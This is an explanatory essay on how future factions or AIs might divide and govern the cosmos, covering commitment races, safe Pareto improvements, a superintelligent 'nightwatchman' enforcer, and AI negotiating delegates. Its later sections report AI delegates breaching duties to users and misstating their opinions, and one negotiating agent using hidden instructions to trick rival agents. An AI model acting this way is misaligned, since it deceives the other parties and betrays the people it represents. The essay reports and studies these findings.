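A threat that works never has to be carried out, so rational agents would carry out threats only when something went wrong. The target might have doubted that the threat was serious, or the two parties might have made conflicting promises.

Commitments are useful in bargaining because they limit the other side's choices. If a negotiator has irrevocably promised to accept no less than 60%, the other party must either take 40% or fight. Each party therefore wants to be the first to make such a promise. In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment. The demands then add up to 120%, and neither successor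 can back down.

Unlike the newcomers, these two AIs can make binding commitments, and they fight because of it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove the incumbents' and newcomers' reason to fight. But the same technology could make collisions more common if parties used it to fix their demands before talking to each other.

More intelligent negotiators may also end up fighting. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The outcome is stable if exactly one of them swerves, but logic alone doesn't determine which one should. Each driver can reasonably expect to win, and drivers who expect to win won't agree to decide by coin toss.

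### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose a way to make conflicts less harmful without settling who should give way. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both commissions send an army, the result is a devastating war.

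If each parliament can see the other's instructions to its commission, the two can agree to change them. Under the new instructions, a commission may only send its country's leader to make the claim, and may not raise an army. It must also treat a clash between the leaders as being as bad as a war, for example because the parliaments cut the commissions' pay by the same amount in both cases. The commissions then face the same decision as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, two leaders now make rival claims in a desert and nobody dies.

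This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off however they would have bargained without it. The parliaments can rely on it without predicting what the commissions will do, as long as they assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a commission that secretly cared about its country instead of its pay might be bolder once it knew there would be no war.

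*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea to games in which the players can pay each other. One example is a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better. But 8 is the largest total available, and with binding payments the two can share it. They promise what they will actually do for each pair of answers, then play a substitute game by writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper.

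| Choices (first player, second player) | Original scores | Scores in the substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new score is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

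In ordinary Chicken with the same scores, nobody can concede, and every outcome except a crash has a total of 6, so payments between the players can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a kind of bond to an outsider. If both players write "dare", they do something harmless worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with −18 together, the same as in a crash. An outsider who thinks each player will dare one time in six should pay 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 for the bond. The players keep that money whatever happens, which raises their average total from 5⅓ to 6. The outsider must have no influence on how they play.

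Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other or throw away some of their own gains made safe improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. But random games may not resemble disputes over galaxies, and the players still have to agree on which improvement to use. Payments made agreement harder by giving the players more ways to divide the gains.

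*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) extends the approach to promises that others can check only afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the approach to choosing rules for other people. The drafters of a settlement could sometimes show that one set of rules was better for everyone than another without predicting how any group would behave under either.

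### Whether clever bargainers would use the remedy

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that bargain through computer programs. The programs keep their original demands, but if those demands are incompatible, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. For example, two AIs could agree to simulate a war and accept the result. In the earlier example, the incumbents would still have a 60% chance of getting everything, but neither side would suffer the 0.1 loss from a real war. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents that met the paper's conditions would each prefer to use such a method, and none would do worse than by giving in completely to the other's demands. The conditions are strict, though. Each agent must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different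 commitments, and the proof assumes that they commit independently.

A different method, called a surrogate goal, aims to make threats harmless. An agent designs its successor to care about some new and otherwise unimportant thing slightly more than about what the agent really values. Anyone threatening the successor should then target the unimportant thing. The successor would concede as much as before, but carrying out the threat would do no real damage.

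Making conflict less destructive might encourage people to demand more. A group that would normally ask for 50% might ask for 60% if it knew that incompatible demands would lead only to a simulated war. Its rivals would then have a reason to refuse to replace real war with simulated war, so the group would need to convince them that its demands didn't depend on whether they agreed to do so.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AIs will probably use these methods without any special effort, but it is not confident. An AI might hastily make a crude commitment that it could not undo. Developers could also rule the methods out by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against other dangers. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The center's informal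 impression was also that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though newer models may do better. Timing could matter as much as intelligence, because surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

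## Keeping agreements across space and time

Groups that signed a treaty instead of going to war would still have to keep it over enormous distances. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Nothing travels faster, so a group that broke its promises could benefit for thousands or even millions of years before the others could respond.

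Forethought gives the example of Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl's mind. If Andy spends his resources on hedonium instead, Earl won't know for 2.5 million years, and will keep making hedonium during that time but get nothing in return. Andy's other trading partners may hear about it even later.

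Delay alone needn't ruin the deal. Suppose each of them gives up 1 unit a year to keep the promise and gains 2 from the other's side of the bargain. Andy then gains 1 unit a year by being honest. If he cheats, he gains 2 units a year until Earl finds out and stops, for a total of 5 million. He would gain as much from 5 million years of honest trade, and 200 times as much from a billion years. If Andy is patient and expects the trade to last, he would keep his word.

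Cheating becomes attractive when the deal is short or when one side has to hand over everything at once. Earl could protect himself by handing over what he owes in small instalments over a very long time, but some things, such as the right to settle a galaxy, are hard to transfer gradually.

### How many messages are possible

Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies 110 million light years across that includes our own. The most distant galaxies would transmit digital representatives, which would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to get back. Tomasik calculates that a trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds.

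He notes that this ignores the expansion of space, which makes each message take longer than the one before, until messages never arrive at all. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the limit. Every message uses up part of the distance that light leaving today can ever cover, which Olson puts at 16.6 billion light years, and so does the voyage that founds the settlement:

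number of messages = 16.6 billion ÷ distance in light years − 1 ÷ ship's speed

The ship's speed is a fraction of the speed of light, and the distances are those between galaxies today. Over 55 million light years, the formula allows about 300 messages, or 150 rounds of Tomasik's congress instead of 10,000. The last round would end roughly 90 billion years from now.

| Distant party | Distance in light years | Messages possible, counting both directions |
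|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | No limit from expansion |
| Nearest large galaxy outside our own group | 6 million | About 2,770 |
| Edge of the Virgo Supercluster, from its centre | 55 million | About 300 |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | About 70 |

Andromeda escapes the limit because gravity holds it and the Milky Way together. But if settlers travelled at nearly the speed of light, those in seven-eighths of the region they eventually reached could never send a message home. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, explains that these limits depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate. If the acceleration stopped, settlers in distant galaxies could keep exchanging messages.

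A congress for the Milky Way alone would need only 100,000 years per round. Our galaxy has about a thousandth of the supercluster's stars, but that is still at least 100 billion, so Tomasik thinks compromise would be worth a great deal even if galaxies never traded with one another.

### Whether anyone could punish a cheat

If Earl did catch Andy cheating, he might want to use force. The AI researcher Beren Millidge considers how a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda would go in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). He assumes that the two sides are about equally strong, that each can use the energy of its whole galaxy, and that nothing travels faster than light.

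The attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts of laser light on a target a few hundred kilometres wide, enough to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The defenders would get no warning, because no sign of the beam could arrive before the beam itself. But the attacker would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably over that time, so the attacker could hit anything built around them, but habitats that changed course at random could be almost anywhere.

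Missiles could steer toward moving targets, but a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. Defenders could make it miss, without destroying it, by giving it a small push with a laser, which would take far less energy than the launch. Invasion ships would have to slow down, and their engines would be visible for thousands of years as they did.

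Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain. The exceptions are attackers who hate the other side enough to accept the loss, and young civilisations that still have everything clustered around their stars. He says he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about details. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence, also argues that any interstellar attack would be a dangerous gamble for the attacker.

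The defender's advantage comes mostly from distance, so it would be much weaker inside the solar system, where light takes hours instead of millions of years. A group that had just arrived somewhere and not yet built its defences would also benefit little from it.

Strong defences would protect each group's share from theft, but they would also help thieves keep what they had stolen. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that the first settlers of a galaxy could keep it. If he is right, they could do so even if they had promised it to someone else. Forethought adds that the neighbours would have little reason to intervene, since each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on an expedition. Past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.

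### Checking a distant computer

To punish Andy, others would have to know that he had cheated. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks the same as one running copies of Earl. Tomasik suggests that factions could send inspectors to each other's galaxies, but notes that the hosts could destroy them. The hosts might have to prove at the next congress that they had left the inspectors alone, but he doubts that anyone could check that either.

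Cryptography might help. Existing methods let a computer prove that it ran a particular program correctly, and checking the proof takes much less work than running the program again. Andy could send Earl such proofs. Producing them takes far more computing than running the program, although future methods may need less.

Proofs of this kind show that a program ran, which is all Earl needs, but they can't show that no other program ran. A group that had promised not to create suffering minds could send proofs for a million harmless programs and secretly run one that created such minds. Observers might try to catch it by comparing the waste heat from its star system with the energy the harmless programs needed. But Millidge points out that missiles could stay hidden by radiating their heat in a beam pointed away from the target, and a cheating group might hide its waste heat the same way. Bans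 are therefore much harder to verify from outside than promises to make something, and the worst harms are ones people would want to ban.

### One settlement that endangers all

A single settlement might also be able to destroy everyone else, and the most discussed way is by triggering vacuum decay. Empty space may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside that would roll farther down if pushed hard enough. If part of space dropped to a lower-energy state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

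Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, wrote to 105 physicists and got 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. On the second question, eleven of the 20 said 0%, some because they thought the hot early universe or later natural events would already have triggered any possible decay. Five said 90% or more, because they thought a determined civilisation could eventually do anything that physics allows.

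Estimates vary on whether someone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, gives a 70% chance that the vacuum is metastable but says that deliberately triggering its decay is probably impossible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about 25% that someone could do it.

If vacuum decay is possible, the danger grows with the number of independent settlements. Jordan Stone argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that this makes a galaxy-wide disaster almost inevitable unless there is very effective government. Suppose there are 100 billion settled star systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing vacuum decay. The chance that at least one does so within a thousand years is 63%. If vacuum decay is impossible, the chance is zero however many settlements there are. A treaty that relied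 on punishment would be useless against this danger, since nobody would survive to carry it out.

### Settling terms before departure

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first self-copying probes leave. The factions could each take a region, or agree on one compromise and send probes everywhere to carry it out. He prefers the second option in one respect, because nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. But either option lasts only if the probes and their descendants keep their original goals.

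Another possibility is to send every faction to every galaxy, in proportion to its share. Ecologists and animal welfarists in Andromeda could then watch each other directly, and most bargaining would happen locally. This would also spread each faction's risk, since a faction eliminated by fighting in 1% of galaxies would keep its place in the other 99%. However, other galaxies might never find out about such a defeat or be able to reverse it. Mixed settlement also gives up much of the benefit of living apart, which matters most to people who can't bear their neighbours' customs.

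### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought develops a passing suggestion in *AI 2040* into a proposal to put an enforcer in every settlement from the start. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after a common term for Nozick's minimal state.

The nightwatchman would prevent a few things and otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves:

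- seizing resources that belong to others
- wasting resources in a race to claim more of space
- doing anything that could destroy other settlements, such as triggering vacuum decay
- creating suffering on an astronomical scale

To do this, the nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor the growth of industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its goals or couldn't interfere with it. It would not let a probe leave without a copy of itself on board, so nightwatchmen would spread as fast as settlement did.

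Nightwatchmen could also enforce contracts between stars, if the parties wanted them to. Earl and Andy could name the nightwatchman in Andromeda as their inspector. It could examine Andy's computers directly and make him keep his promise, so Earl would not have to wait 2.5 million years to find out whether he had been cheated. Nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for shared goods, though Forethought is less sure about this.

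If people voted for a new ban, or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, messages changing the rules would go out to every nightwatchman. Forethought expects people to find most such dangers before they leave the solar system, so it thinks few safety updates would be necessary. A settlement too far away to reply might still receive messages for a time, but the senders would never learn whether it had obeyed.

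Nightwatchmen have to go with the first probes, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. A slow probe, or one that couldn't copy itself, might be harmless without a nightwatchman, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be to pose a threat. A single capable probe launched without a nightwatchman could defeat the plan, so everyone able to launch one would have to accept the rules beforehand or be prevented from launching without permission. The proposal therefore depends on an early agreement on Earth, much like Tomasik's.

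### How reliable it would have to be

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. If nightwatchmen guarded 10²¹ stars, each would need a chance of failure far below one in 10²¹. That standard makes sense for vacuum decay, because one failure could destroy everything within reach. Forethought accepts looser enforcement of taxes, where overlooking some unpaid bills would do little harm.

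Its researchers see a shared flaw as one of the main drawbacks. Each nightwatchman would be the strongest force in its star system, and if they were all identical, they would all have the same bugs. Using different designs would limit the damage but raise the chance that at least one design was bad. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every settlement has a flawed nightwatchman. Using ten designs makes that almost impossible but raises the chance of at least one flawed design to nearly 10%. Ten designs are a good way to avoid losing everything if a flaw ruins only the settlements that rely on that design, but one design is safer if a flaw allows someone to trigger vacuum decay.

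Another drawback is lock-in. A code that forbade too much, or was too hard to change, could block moral progress for billions of years. If it forbade too little, or was too easy to change, rogue groups would evade or rewrite it. Forethought suggests delaying launches, and also argues that the proposal locks in less than most alternatives. For example, it leaves people far more freedom than a single wise AI that made every important decision.

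The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely to detect superweapons, unauthorised launches and plots to disable it, which might mean monitoring every large industrial site. Some people would think this surveillance made the future worse even if the nightwatchman never abused its position. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, since a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. But most lives might come after that point, and the people living then would have no protection against a cruel ruler in their own galaxy.

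Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power. It hopes that people will one day be able to build AI systems with precise, provable limits on what they do. Without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal.

### Goals that last for millions of years

Such a guarantee would also have to hold for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that an AGI could preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years or more, while Tomasik doubts that a complex mind could do so if it kept learning.

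Simple copying errors are the easier part of the problem. Suppose a nightwatchman stores 101 copies of its code, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage each year. Once a year, it compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. The chance that most of the copies are damaged in the same year is about 10⁻⁷³, so the code would almost certainly survive a trillion years.

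Comparing copies doesn't help if the original was wrong, or if an enemy alters most of the copies at once. Comparison also preserves only the words of a rule. A ban on astronomical suffering has to apply to kinds of mind its writers never imagined, and someone has to decide whether those minds suffer. If the nightwatchman learns as it goes, its interpretation may drift. If it periodically resets itself to an earlier state, its understanding may become outdated, and the people it guards may learn to outwit it.

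The nightwatchman's task is still easier than preserving an entire civilisation's values, because it only has to keep enforcing a short list of bans. The inhabitants of a galaxy could otherwise change their religion, politics and tastes as often as they liked. Tomasik expects galaxies that don't communicate to drift apart in their beliefs and values, which could eventually lead to conflict, but this drift would matter much less under Forethought's plan.

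Allowing updates brings back some of the difficulty, because a nightwatchman that obeys new instructions is only as stable as the people who send them. A message from a legitimate government may arrive millions of years after a coup has replaced that government. Requiring approval from many separate settlements would make a takeover harder but would also slow the correction of mistakes. Eventually the most distant settlements will be out of range of any message, and their nightwatchmen will have to keep enforcing the last version of the code they received.

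## What AI negotiators could change

Everyone able to launch a probe would first have to accept the nightwatchman's rules, and billions of people with different values might want a say in them. Talks on that scale would be slow and expensive for human negotiators. Some writers hope that AI delegates, systems that bargain for a person or group, could make agreement easy enough that most worthwhile deals would happen.

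### Why the cost of bargaining matters

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people can settle conflicts over side effects such as pollution themselves. Suppose a factory gains $5,000 a year by burning coal, and the smoke does $3,000 of harm to its neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory can buy permission for any price between $3,000 and $5,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour would pay at most $3,000 to stop the smoke, which is less than the factory would lose by stopping. The factory burns coal either way, and the legal right only affects whether the neighbour is paid.

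Now suppose that making a deal costs $2,500 in legal fees. Permission to burn coal is worth only $2,000 more to the factory than it costs the neighbour, so if the neighbour has the right to clean air, the two make no deal and lose that gain. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. These can easily prevent a moral trade too. Victoria and Paul's exchange was worth a few hundred dollars a year, so the fee for an afternoon of a lawyer's time could have made it not worth arranging.

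In his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, imagines that everyone has a personal AI advocate. Because a woman's child has asthma, her agent charges delivery trucks for using her street. Each truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents clear the road for her at no charge.

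Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, similarly expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating, making and enforcing contracts, and finding out what people want. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and sellers who obscure their prices, and leave open whether people will be better off overall.

| Cost of a deal | How delegates could lower it | What would still be hard |
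|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | Compare one person's wishes with those of millions of others | Some groups have nothing that the others want |
| Drafting | Write terms for thousands of special cases | Nobody can foresee every case over millions of years |
| Checking | Monitor the other side and release payments from escrow | A group may do in secret what it promised not to do |
| Revealing preferences | Use cryptography to share a conclusion without the private data behind it | The data may be a lie |

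Coase's argument also assumes that everyone knows who starts with which rights. Krier points out that starting rights affect the result even when bargaining is easy, because a poor farmer who needs cash might sell the right to clean air for very little. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democracies change them, but no such body of law exists for galaxies. In the earlier example of reformers and traditionalists, delegates would first have to know whether the traditionalists had a right to their custom or the reformers had a right to be free of it.

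### An AI mediator for groups that disagree

The best-known experiment on disagreements over values is Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' (2024) study of British political opinions, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated in ideal conditions.

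Each member of a group of about five people privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading statements and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new versions in response.

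In 75 groups, the researchers also made one person the mediator and offered them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, but the human mediators were not professionals.

The discussions also changed people's minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation, but didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The AI may not have caused all of the change, because opinions converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human mediator beat it. Consulting people privately and then proposing a common text may work whether a person or an AI does it.

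The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. Bargainers over the far future would probably have some disputes where opinions shift and some where they don't. They would also have something to lose, whereas participants in the study gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Some participants may have endorsed a statement because it fairly summarized a disagreement.

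Critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't think people should organise a discussion around reaching consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the machine's results with a less encouraging survey of 1,850 Germans about using AI in deliberation, though the respondents didn't judge any AI output.

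### Agents that bargain over points and prices

Most other experiments give the agents a score to maximise. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

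In a published study of more than 180,000 AI negotiations, agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals but claimed less of the value in those deals than other agents, while domineering agents claimed more. MIT Sloan's announcement of the study, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), describes an agent instructed that only winning mattered. Its rivals often walked away, so it struggled to gain much for itself.

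The lease and the job offer are the closest to moral trade, because each side could concede on the issues it cared about less, as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists do. But the researchers set the scores, and no agent had a commitment it would refuse to trade. A group that could express its values as scores might not want a language model to negotiate for it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compared language models with rule-based, search-based and other negotiating programs in a simulated market, and the language models lost to the two strongest programs in the large majority of comparisons. Language models would be more useful for people who can explain their morality only in words.

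Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied how much control people want to keep in a negotiation. In their experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. In one game an AI suggested offers, in another it commented on offers the player had drafted, and in a third it could bargain by itself. Players most often preferred the game with suggestions (44%), and 19% preferred full delegation, but only full delegation significantly raised the groups' total gains. Even players who didn't use the AI gained 21.6% more when others did, because they received better offers.

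The players did worse with suggestions because they changed or ignored good ones. That is clearly a mistake when the aim is to collect valuable chips. But in a negotiation over moral views, changing or ignoring a suggestion may be the only sign that the AI has misunderstood what someone believes.

In December 2025, Claude models from the AI company Anthropic interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them for a week without consulting them again (*Project Deal*, 2026). The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. Most were satisfied, although one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The experiment shows that people will let an AI buy and sell for them, but not whether they would let one make concessions over their religion.

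### When one side has the better delegate

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without real exchanges. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some people a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the versions, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12. But people rated their deals as equally fair with either model. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed version and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

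Other studies suggest that a better model's advantage varies. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. If a group with a share of 10 billion galaxies faced a similar penalty, it would lose 200 million of them, but it would still do far better than by losing a war. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a more capable model acting as buyer left more of the gains to the seller than an aggressive older model did.

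Skill at writing instructions matters too. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of humans bargaining directly, and who designed an agent often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared.

In an essay on the Cosmos Institute blog, Krier responds to a reader's worry that a world of contracts for everything would favour rich people with better agents. Krier argues that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could provide basic agents as they provide public defenders. The phone comparison is weak, because a phone works just as well when someone else has a better one, whereas a negotiator's success depends on the other side's skill. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions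 another remedy, in which agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce some inequality, for example by weakening the power of online platforms over their users.

Factions dividing the cosmos would need some way to ensure, before talks began, that their AI negotiators were about equally capable. Nash's bargaining solution assumes equally skilled bargainers, and a group that agreed to terms while its rival had a much better AI might later consider those terms unfair.

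### Whether delegates represent people faithfully

A skilled AI negotiator can still breach its duties to the person it represents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models fulfil the legal duties an agent owes to that person. Depending on the model, they got the right outcome without breaching a duty 6% to 75% of the time, and 48% of the agreements they reached breached at least one duty.

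Delegates can also misstate their users' opinions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user and then joins political discussions while the user is away. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make the agents' opinions more distinctive. The agents may have been expressing the language model's views instead of their users', though similarity is an imperfect measure of accuracy and the comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews.

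If every faction's AI delegate came from similar models, the delegates might agree easily because they shared the same defaults. The factions would then sign a treaty that none of them would have written. This danger is greater for agreements about values than for agreements about prices.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up to the Habermas Machine study, warns that an AI mediator of this kind may misjudge the preferences of people who struggle to express themselves or who write in non-standard English. It might also misjudge the preferences of a small sect with unusual beliefs, since the model's training data would contain few examples of people like the sect's members.

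Vague agreements hide such errors. Low and colleagues used AI judges to compare ten ways of writing a consensus statement. The statements that agents found most representative were usually too general to act on, and when the researchers asked a model to be specific, agents were less likely to feel that its statements represented their views. A treaty on suffering in digital minds would have the same difficulty, because most groups could accept "avoid cruelty" but not a precise list of banned programs.

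Krier expects competition to solve much of this because users will abandon agents that serve them badly, but users have to notice the bad service first. Anthropic's volunteers mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker model, and only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions on Habermolt ever corrected an opinion.

### Cheaper ways to exploit people

The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used hidden instructions to trick its rivals into revealing the terms they would accept. A human negotiator would probably have ignored the trick. The agent's rivals rated it among the worst to deal with, which lowered its overall ranking. That penalty would matter less to a group that expected to make a single deal covering the whole future.

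Lower costs also help people who make threats. Suppose preparing a threat costs $1,000 and one target in a thousand gives in and pays $100,000. Each threat then brings in $100 on average, so it isn't worth making. If an AI can research each target and write the message for $10, each threat earns an average profit of $90, and the 999 targets who refuse may suffer if the threatener follows through. An honest delegate can make threats easier by announcing what its user cares about most. In Forethought's example, Alice can threaten Bob with cruelty to animals only because she knows he cares about them.

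People may have good reasons to keep bargaining difficult. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that transaction costs can be high even when there are few parties and they can communicate freely. They call some of these costs voluntary. For example, a group might refuse to let its delegate receive any offers about its holy places, so that nobody could pressure it over them.

Krier accepts that some things should have no price. He thinks the state must stop people from releasing a deadly pathogen, not negotiate with them, and must enforce the contracts agents make. He also grants that no outside body can enforce a contract with the government itself, so easier bargaining doesn't solve the problem of binding commitments.

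### Free riders and holdouts

Krier suggests that the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition against a polluting factory. This would remove the work of organising, but it wouldn't give each resident a reason to join. Suppose smoke costs each resident $100 a year, and the factory, which has a right to pollute, would install filters for $400,000 a year. If everyone pays $40, each gains $60. A resident who doesn't pay while the others do gains the full $100. A loyal agent would therefore keep its user out of the coalition, or claim that its user didn't mind smoke, and if all the agents did this, the factory wouldn't install the filters. Forethought's model of voluntary contracts for shared goods leaves out bargaining costs, and the contracts still usually fail.

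If the residents have a right to clean air instead, the factory needs everyone's permission, and any resident can hold out for a huge payment. Krier proposes that members of such a group privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine these prices into one offer that pays everyone the same amount. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, which is true for most members. But if everyone has to be satisfied, the person with the highest price sets the payment. If ten homeowners would each accept $6,000 or less and a developer can afford $10,000 each, the one whose true minimum is $6,000 can ask for $9,000 and get it.

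His other remedy is a tax on the price each person claims. At a rate of 2%, someone who demanded $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing but also punish sincere people. Monks who would not sell their shrine for any sum would have to name a price anyway or pay an unlimited tax.

Three or more parties may not settle even if every offer is free. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an example in which some parties can always break up an agreement by offering a different one. If three equal groups were dividing the galaxies, two of them could likewise break up any division. Coase said such examples had not changed his views. Faster AI delegates might only go through the rejected deals more quickly, unless the parties first agreed on a rule for when to stop.

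Even with Krier's delegates negotiating for them, people would still need a government that can tax if they wanted to pay for goods that everyone shares, because a state that only enforces contracts can't make anyone sign one.

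## What past settlements show

Past treaties that settled disputes over values and unclaimed land are evidence on questions that theory leaves open, such as whether separation works when people care how others live, and whether a weak group can rely on a strong one's promises.

### Religion by territory

By the 1550s the Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of mostly German states, had split between Catholics and Lutherans. *The 30 Years' War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague* (Wilson 2018) explains that Europeans at the time thought tolerating a false faith endangered their own salvation. They therefore had strong preferences about other people's religion. Yet in 1555, after two wars, the two sides agreed to the Peace of Augsburg, which let most princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territories.

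*The Religious Peace of Augsburg* (German History in Documents and Images) gives the terms in translation. Rulers promised not to attack each other over religion, convert one another's subjects or take those subjects under their protection. Subjects who rejected their ruler's religion could sell their property, pay what they owed and leave. Followers of faiths other than Catholicism and Lutheranism got no protection. The parties called the peace provisional until Christians reunited, but agreed to keep it even if that never happened, so nobody had to admit that the other religion might be right.

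No outside power guaranteed the Peace of Augsburg, which depended on the imperial courts and on neither side being able to crush the other. Apart from local fighting, it lasted 63 years, the longest peace in modern German history until 2008. Its weak point was the land ruled by bishops and abbots, about a seventh of the Empire. Catholics and Lutherans could not agree on what should happen if a bishop became Lutheran, so King Ferdinand decreed that the bishop must resign. When the archbishop of Cologne converted and refused to resign, Catholic forces fought for five years to replace him.

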